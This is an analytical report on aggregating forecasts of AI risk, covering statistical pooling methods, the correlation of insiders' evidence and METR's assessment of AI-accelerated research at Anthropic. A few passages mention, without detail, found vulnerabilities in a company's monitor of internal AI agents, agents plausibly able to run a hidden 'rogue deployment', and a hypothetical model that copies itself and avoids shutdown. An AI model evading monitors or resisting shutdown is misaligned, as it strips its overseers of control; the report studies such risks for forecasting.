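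*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) uses people's predictions of others' forecasts to choose one of the existing forecasts. If 20% of those predictions are higher than the average forecast, the method chooses the forecast at the 80th percentile. In the example with four people, none is higher, so the method chooses the highest forecast, David's 20%. The method worked best with more than about 30 people and when forecasts varied widely, as they do for AI risk. However, it can choose a correct forecast only if somebody has made one.

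Peker's *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (2022) studies a way to avoid the second question. The organiser pays everyone for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own forecast, which gives experts a reason to exaggerate their private evidence. If the four people above all exaggerated by the right amount, they would report 10%, 15.7%, 27.1% and 32.9%, and the plain average would be the right answer, 21.4%. In experiments, experts did shift their answers towards their private evidence. The method is harder to apply to forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could collect the payment if it happened.

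Pivoting, like Palley and Satopää's weights, assumes that private evidence is something like a set of samples of the quantity being estimated, so that enough samples would reveal it. This assumption fits the rate at which a model attacks its monitoring software, but nobody has a sample of civilisations that built superhuman AI, and even all the insiders' evidence together would leave the outcome uncertain.

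Minimal pivoting can also work poorly for small probabilities. Palley and Soll found that it helped most for coins that were close to fair and less for coins that nearly always landed the same way. If a panel's average risk of extinction is 3% and its members expect the others to say 7%, the minimal pivot gives −1%. Rilling raises such negative results to zero, but zero is a poor estimate of extinction risk.

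People may also be wrong when they predict others' estimates. If everyone assumes that other people think as they do, f equals g and pivoting changes nothing. If news coverage leads a panel to overestimate how worried its members are, pivoting lowers the risk estimate even though nobody has reassuring evidence.

### Learning from a contrarian minority

Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for signs of private knowledge in the forecasts themselves. If most people say 10% but a few say 80%, the distribution has a long tail on the high side. Statisticians measure such lopsidedness as skewness, which is positive when the tail points upwards. Forecasts with an average near zero have an upward tail anyway, because nobody can go below 0%. The researchers therefore subtract the skewness of a standard smooth curve (a beta distribution) with the same average and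 spread. Their rule is

final log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the average + c × cube root of the excess skewness.

The numbers a, b and c come from resolved questions. If c is positive, minorities have tended to be right, so the rule moves the answer towards the minority; a negative c moves it away.

The researchers tested the rule on 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, always scoring it on questions they had not used to fit it. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.098, the extremized average 0.061 and the skew-adjusted version 0.046. The fitted c was positive, so the minorities in that tournament tended to be well informed. Allowing for them also raised the best extremizing factor from 3.4 to 4.8, because a group's average can be moved further toward 0 or 1 when no informed minority disagrees. On 500 general knowledge statements, the skew adjustment improved the extremized average's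 score less, from 0.107 to 0.098.

Powell and colleagues suggest that knowledge in these fields is "lumpy", meaning that a few people hold a decisive fact or concept that the others lack. That could be true of some AI questions, such as the release date of a model that staff have already seen. It's hard to see what the decisive fact about extinction would be. People who give high estimates may instead have a different starting probability or a different theory of how AI will develop. Using the method requires knowing whether such minorities are usually right about catastrophes, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to fit c to. Using the positive c from geopolitics would assume that they are usually right.

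### Guarantees for the worst case

Another approach is to choose the rule that does the least harm in the worst case, without estimating the overlap. Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Rann Smorodinsky introduced this version of the problem in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017). The listener sees only the forecasts, with no track record, and is compared with an imaginary rival who also knows every expert's evidence and how it arose. The listener's regret is the difference between their expected Brier scores, and a robust rule keeps the largest possible regret small.

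The table shows the smallest regret that any known rule can guarantee with two experts. The last column is for listeners who also ask each expert to predict the other's forecast, as in Kong's analysis.

| What the listener can assume | Forecasts only | Forecasts and predictions of the other |
|---|---|---|
| One expert knows everything the other knows, and possibly more | 0.0225 | 0 |
| The experts' evidence is independent, given the outcome | 0.0226 | 0.0026 |
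| Nothing about how their evidence is related | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The guarantee in the last row is worthless, since always answering 50% achieves it. Kong gives an example that shows why. Two people each see a different flip of a fair coin, and the event happens if the flips differ. Each person says 50% and expects the other to say 50%, so their answers reveal nothing, even though the two flips together determine whether the event will happen.

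*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* extended the problem in April 2026 to evidence about a hidden cause that only makes the outcome more or less likely. The earlier example of insiders who learn whether AI is hard to control has this structure. If the experts' evidence about the cause is independent, a weighted sum of their log-odds guarantees a regret of at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. The regret of several older rules can exceed 0.03. If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, the worst-case regret is again 0.25, even for a listener who knows exactly how often each expert gives each forecast. A listener with each expert's full track record therefore still needs to know how their evidence overlaps.

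These guarantees are weaker than they sound when the event is rare. Someone who answers 0% when the right answer is 15% has a regret of 0.15², or 0.0225. If the right answer to an extinction question never exceeds 15%, a listener who ignores every expert and always answers 0% would satisfy the guarantee for independent evidence.

The extremizing factor of 1.73 comes from a theorem in Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). Frongillo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, in the worst case, combining all the forecasts is only a constant factor better than following one expert at random. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, leaves open how best to combine probabilities. The theorem also assumes diminishing returns, which Neyman and Roughgarden call substitutable signals, and this assumption may fail for AI. For example, one insider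 might know that a model can copy itself to other computers, and another that it tries to avoid being shut down, and each fact is more alarming in combination with the other.

Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin take an intermediate approach in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021). They assume a listener who understands each source in isolation but not how the sources are related. They let the correlation vary only within limits and consider the worst case after seeing what the sources reported.

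A listener who can't measure r can still set limits on it and use the overlap formula to get a range. For the ten insiders who moved from 10% to 25%, a listener who is sure only that r lies between 0.2 and 0.8 gets a range from 30% to 85%. A government deciding whether to take precautions might plan for 85%, while one deciding whether to halt a valuable technology might want the case for halting it to hold even at 30%. Giving a range is more honest than picking a single r, but somebody still has to justify the limits. The listener would also need each insider's likelihood ratio, which nobody can calculate from an estimate of extinction risk alone.

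### Estimating correlations from past errors

With enough resolved questions, a listener can measure overlap instead of guessing. Suppose two people's estimates have no bias, their errors have variances v₁ and v₂, and c is the covariance between the errors. The weight on the first person that minimises the squared error of a weighted average is

w₁ = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c),

and the second person gets the rest. If their typical errors are 10 and 20 percentage points and correlate at 0.4, the weaker forecaster gets a weight of 6%. If the errors correlate at 0.8, that weight is −33%, because the weaker forecaster is then mainly useful for revealing the error they share. A moderate mistake about the correlation can therefore give someone's opinion the wrong sign.

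For roughly normal errors, the standard error of a measured correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, where n is the number of questions. With 25 questions and a true r of 0.5, the standard error is 0.15, so the plausible range for r is 0.2 to 0.8, the same range that put the ten insiders' combined probability between 30% and 85%. With 400 questions, the plausible range for r narrows to about 0.43 to 0.58, which puts the combined probability between 40% and 52%.

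Larger panels need more data because each pair of members has its own correlation, and ten people form 45 pairs. If a panel has answered fewer questions than it has members, some set of weights will usually fit the past perfectly by chance. Peker notes that the right weights are typically unknown and that methods based on past data are limited by the amount and reliability of that data.

On yes/no questions, forecasters' errors can correlate even when their evidence doesn't overlap. If two people both say 10% and the event happens, both are wrong by 90 points, however different their evidence was. In the example of the separate memos, the gaps between the insiders' forecasts and the outcome correlate at 0.92, although their evidence is completely independent. Putting 0.92 into the overlap formula would wrongly treat them as almost a single judge. The r in that formula is the correlation among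 cases with the same outcome, so a researcher should measure it separately for events that happened and events that did not. If only 10% of events happen, a researcher needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 that did, and can't get even one case of AI extinction.

### AI systems as correlated forecasters

Few people have answered 1,000 forecasting questions, but an AI system can do so easily. AI systems are now good enough for their forecasts to matter. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about novel events.

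The comparison is weaker because the superforecasters had last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance to 2026. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

Accurate AI forecasters are not necessarily independent of one another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecaster is usually a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides its research. He asked two companies' systems whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. One estimated a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. This close agreement is reassuring if the systems reached their estimates separately, but much less so if they found the same web pages or run on the same underlying model.

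The AI judges described earlier shared many of their errors, but they were marking answers rather than predicting events, so the correlation between AI forecasters' errors could differ. That correlation should be easy to measure. ForecastBench gives a system a preliminary ranking once 225 of its questions about public data have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. With 225 independent questions, the standard error of a correlation near 0.4 is under 0.06. For ten equally correlated systems, the effective number of independent systems would then be between about 1.8 and 2.8.

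The real uncertainty is larger, because the questions aren't independent either. ForecastBench generates many of them from financial and economic data, and one fall in the stock market could decide dozens at once. Adding questions from the same fortnight would reduce the uncertainty less than adding questions from another fortnight.

A correlation measured on share prices is also weak evidence of how much AI forecasters overlap on extinction. These systems have mostly learned from the same public text, including estimates that researchers and superforecasters have published. If ten systems all estimate 10%, they may be repeating a figure the listener has already counted.

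Researchers can, however, measure how far a report moves an AI forecaster's estimate. They can give the report to one copy of the system, withhold it from another, and compare the two forecasts. They can't run this experiment on people, and someone listening to human insiders doesn't know how far a given report moved their estimates. The experiment works only for documents that the system did not see in training.

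## What do AI company insiders know, and what distorts what they say?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside nonprofit that tests leading AI models, eleven weeks of access to its internal records and staff, and METR then published its conclusions. METR's assessment is the best public evidence of what insiders know that other people don't. Several outside forecasters revised their estimates within a week because of it, so anyone combining insiders' and outsiders' estimates has to avoid counting the same evidence several times.

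### What insiders can see

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic showed it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR saw measurements from two stages of training, pretraining (learning from huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It also saw computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's performance, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

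Unreleased models matter a lot for judging the pace of progress. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the scores of internal models rule that out. Insiders also know when their company starts using each model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that staff can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation.

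Insiders learn about failures early too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. During the exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

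These kinds of evidence help answer different questions. Training measurements and benchmark scores help predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. They are much less informative about whether people could control it at that level. Incidents and monitoring failures are more useful for that. An insider can therefore have excellent private information about timelines and very little about the risk of extinction.

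### What crosses company lines

Colleagues at one company use the same internal models and can often read the same internal results, so fifteen interviews there largely reflect the same evidence. Colleagues can still interpret that evidence differently. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

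Anthropic's redactions roughly show what information stays inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, so it presumably believes they don't already have it. If so, an insider at Google DeepMind would lack most of this evidence, although DeepMind may have learned similar things from its own training runs.

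Some evidence spreads between companies because people change jobs, companies publish test results, and evaluators visit more than one company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people knowing. If an OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee both became more worried because of this conclusion, their estimates share evidence even if neither has seen the other's models.

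### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team reviewed staffing data and employee surveys. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The team did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

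In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's estimates of the pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace.

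| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using redacted evidence too | about 2 |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

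METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Any such estimate depends heavily on the earlier pace, because it is calculated by dividing by that pace. If Anthropic's true earlier pace was a third higher than its scores suggest, the 1.9 falls to 1.4 with no change in the company's current pace.

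METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent". It called that judgment substantially uncertain. Without human help, AI could not yet add anything major to the core work of training models, although researchers saw "signs of life".

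Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its findings, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

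METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

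The result may not extend to work that is hard to grade. Later in November, METR published new tests of AI on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI could improve faster at gradable tasks without improving faster at choosing what to study next, which is a large part of research.

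### One report behind several forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its dates on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that its forecasters all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change in its forecasts.

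Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation gives the same answer. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and crediting AI with 80% of that increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in the group's most aggressive model.

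They checked the new dates with several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are less independent than they look. One uses only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate. Another extrapolates Anthropic's published graph of the share of its research that AI has automated. A third extrapolates workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and said the result agreed with other methods.

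Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, used the public version to make another forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so effective labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10 times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

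That figure is close to the result of informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement supports METR's estimate only mildly, because Cotra considered values well above or below 10 plausible, so many poll results would have been consistent with it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The forecasters also discussed their work with one another. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments four days before Kokotajlo and Lifland's own update appeared. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. Suppose also that three outside forecasters started at 20% and each moved to 43% after reading METR's report. Each has treated the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the listener mistakes the three forecasts for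 independent evidence, the odds go from 1/4 to 27/4, a probability of 87%. Counting the report once gives 43%. If the listener has already read the report and moved to 43%, the three forecasts add only what the forecasters worked out for themselves.

Their forecasts have some value, since it takes skill to turn a pace of progress into a date. But an error in METR's estimate would carry over into all of them. If the true acceleration were 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, the same calculation would give a speedup from AI of only 1.24. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so at the low end of METR's range, the finding that surprised so many forecasters would be within what Greenblatt expected.

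### Do insiders forecast differently?

If inside evidence strongly favoured one view of AI, people at AI companies should give noticeably different forecasts from everybody else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 27 AI company staff, 69 economists, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

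Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They then forecast the economy, both overall and under each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly economic growth in 2045–2049 and of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050. "AI experts" are the industry staff and policy researchers combined.

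| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | In the labour force | In the labour force if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues concluded that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance and superforecasters gave it 45%. Among AI experts, the middle half of the answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%. A listener can therefore infer little about someone's forecast from the fact that they work on AI.

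The study can't settle whether company staff know something others don't. Most of its analyses merge them with policy researchers, which would dilute any difference. The sample of company staff is also small. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of 27 industry staff and 38 superforecasters would have to differ by about ten points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Only 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and those who did may not be typical. The survey also had no question about the probability of extinction.

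Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. In the table, the groups' forecasts for both growth and the labour force differ most when everyone assumes the same rapid progress. Sharing unreleased benchmark scores would do little to close those gaps. Something similar may be true of extinction forecasts. If two people agree that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 but disagree about whether it would obey its makers, showing them both a secret training curve won't resolve their disagreement.

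### Who takes the jobs, and who owns the shares

People who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. This alone can make a company's safety team look as if it has alarming evidence. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI engineers who have all read the same public papers, 800 put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 200 put it at 20%, for an average of 5.6%. If people in the second group are ten times as likely to take a safety job, the average on safety teams is about 15% before any member has seen private evidence.

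Polls of people who work on AI safety therefore partly measure who enters the field. This applies to both an internal survey at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. To judge the effect of inside evidence, a listener needs to know how much people's estimates changed after they joined. The direction of selection is less clear across a whole AI company, because some of the people who worry most refuse to work at one and others resign, as Coxon did in September.

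Financial interest should push insiders towards short timelines and low risk estimates. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, in what Newsroom America called a blockbuster offering. An employee with shares gains if investors believe the next model will be extraordinary, and may lose if governments believe it could kill people and restrict it. If that is right, a listener should discount an insider's claim of rapid progress more than the same person's claim that the progress is dangerous. But warnings can also serve insiders' financial interest, because saying that AI could end the world advertises how powerful the product is.

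### Anchors and cascades

People who can't calculate a probability tend to start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Many estimates of AI risk have been published, including the 5% and 10% from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Suppose an insider's evidence supports 30%, but the insider starts from a familiar 10% and moves only halfway to 30% in log-odds, giving an answer of 18%. If ten colleagues do the same, their answers will cluster more tightly than their evidence justifies, and close to a figure the listener had already heard.

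The factor of two could also be an anchor. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Everyone who estimates the pace knows that the threshold is two. METR had measurements to constrain its answer, unlike people who estimate extinction risk, but the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the threshold might still have influenced its judgment.

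Anchoring is worst when each person hears the earlier answers. Suppose staff take turns saying whether they think the next model will automate most of their work. Each starts at 50% and has one private clue, which is right two times in three. The first two people have clues for "yes" and say "yes". The third has a clue for "no" but can infer the first two clues from the answers, and so reasonably says "yes" as well. Everyone after that can also count two clues for "yes" against at most one for "no", so they say "yes" whatever their own clue is, which is called an information cascade.

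Ten people have now said "yes", but a listener has learned only the first two clues. Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they support a probability of 80%. Treating the answers as ten independent clues would give 99.9%. The first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine, in which case everyone gives the wrong answer.

Exact probabilities would prevent this cascade, because the third person's lower number would reveal the contrary clue. Rounded statements such as "above 10%" allow the cascade again. Brinsa reports that people voted in Anthropic's polls on how much AI speeds up its staff by adding emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace chat program where colleagues can see the votes already cast. That setup can also produce a cascade, so the first votes may have influenced the average of 12.

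### What staff surveys can miss

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of 16 employees as evidence. In May, METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

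Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". With 16 respondents, a single answer is worth six percentage points. The coarse questions are probably a bigger problem. If respondents are asked only whether a model can replace a researcher, they should answer "no" whether it speeds up research by 10% or doubles the pace. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that substantial acceleration was possible before full automation, and six months later METR estimated that such an acceleration was under way.

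METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Here public evidence supported the insiders' conclusion better than their own survey answers did.

### Reasons to understate

Most of the distortions described so far would make safety staff sound too alarmed, but companies and their employees also have reasons to sound too calm. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, which the public version left out. METR calculated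 that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR went further in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies can be liable for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so they have a reason to mention risks there that they might play down elsewhere.

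Individuals may understate the risk for other reasons. An employee who privately puts the risk of extinction at 30% has to explain, to friends and perhaps to themselves, why they still go to work, and a figure of 10% is easier to defend. People who give warnings can also lose colleagues, promotions or, in METR's case, access.

A listener who doesn't know which pressures are stronger should widen the range instead of shifting the estimate. If an insider says 10%, and bias could have raised or lowered the odds by up to a factor of three, the unbiased figure is between 3.6% and 25%.

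### How much a warning should move a listener

A warning is evidence of high risk only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if the risk were low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of safety staff would warn the public if the risk of catastrophe were high, and 70% would do so if it were low. A warning from one of them then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and should raise a listener's probability that the risk is high from 10% to 12.5%.

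Silence from the same person would be much stronger evidence. The person would have a 10% chance of staying silent if the risk were high and a 30% chance if it were low, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The listener's probability that the risk is high should then fall from 10% to 3.6%. The next table shows how the effect of a warning depends on who gives it, again with invented numbers.

| Speaker | Would warn if risk is high | Would warn if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 10% to |
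|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Engineer with valuable shares | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Sales executive | 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% |

Independent warnings from ten safety researchers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 58%. If the researchers' errors correlate at 0.5, the overlap formula gives roughly 15%.

Honest people with real findings can produce such weak warnings. A test like the one in the earlier memo comes out alarming in 60% of dangerous worlds and 20% of the others. Suppose an insider looks at ten such tests, all independent, and speaks out if any is alarming. The insider will then speak out almost always in the dangerous worlds and 89% of the time in the others. If the listener hears only that one test was alarming, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Hearing how many tests the insider looked at, and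 how all of them turned out, would give the listener back the lost evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have been alarmed before METR reported its finding. He says people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to short timelines, and that anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November had made a mistake earlier. Six weeks before METR's finding, Anthropic had also published an estimate of at least 1.5. The published estimate is the stronger part of this argument. Outsiders who believed that safety staff would have given warnings whatever the evidence were right to change their minds only a little in response to them. METR's finding deserved more weight because METR could have reported no acceleration and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected a substantial one.

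Redactions filter evidence too, and their effect depends on why the company makes them. If a company runs one test like the memo's, publishes every reassuring result and hides half of the alarming ones, it publishes nothing in 30% of dangerous worlds and 10% of the others. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as an alarming result. If it instead hides half of all results to keep them from competitors, it publishes nothing half the time in both kinds of world, so its silence is not evidence either way.

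Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment implies that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect its lead, a reason that neither supports nor rules out that reading. METR, which saw the evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to combine it.

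## Who has forecast AI progress best so far, and does it tell us whom to weight?

If access to a company's secrets makes people better forecasters, or if money and selection make them worse, their track records should show some sign of it. Researchers have scored several batches of AI forecasts made since 2022. Most of the comparisons are between experts, superforecasters and the public, with company staff grouped with other experts, so they are better evidence about expertise than about inside information.

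### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts deliberated in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accurate predictions and for explanations that made others' predictions more accurate, so everyone had a reason to share what they knew. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

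Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The table uses data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test competition mathematics, exam knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
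| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score these as yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts get 0.58. The experts did better on all four questions, though the results badly surprised them too. The comparison also favours anyone who expected a lot of progress, because all four outcomes happened. Someone who gave 99% to every AI milestone on the list would have won easily. A fair test would also include milestones that AI missed.

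The experts' lead disappears when questions on other subjects are included. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

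The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air that year, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, but were more accurate only on AI. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain both results, even if the experts had no better evidence about AI than the superforecasters.

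Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. But individuals failed to beat two trivial rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was probably a little better than predicting no change, but showed no sign of beating the trend line. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

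### A panel with monthly forecasts

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and will survey the same people every month for three years. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the industry members, about 6% of all the experts, worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). Even if inside information made those 20 much more accurate, their forecasts would barely move the expert median.

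Different kinds of expert made similar forecasts. The organisers compared every pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters' answers were indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of forecasts and implied less progress in 26%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts.

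Individuals disagree much more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and half to the uncertainty each person expressed. It also reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

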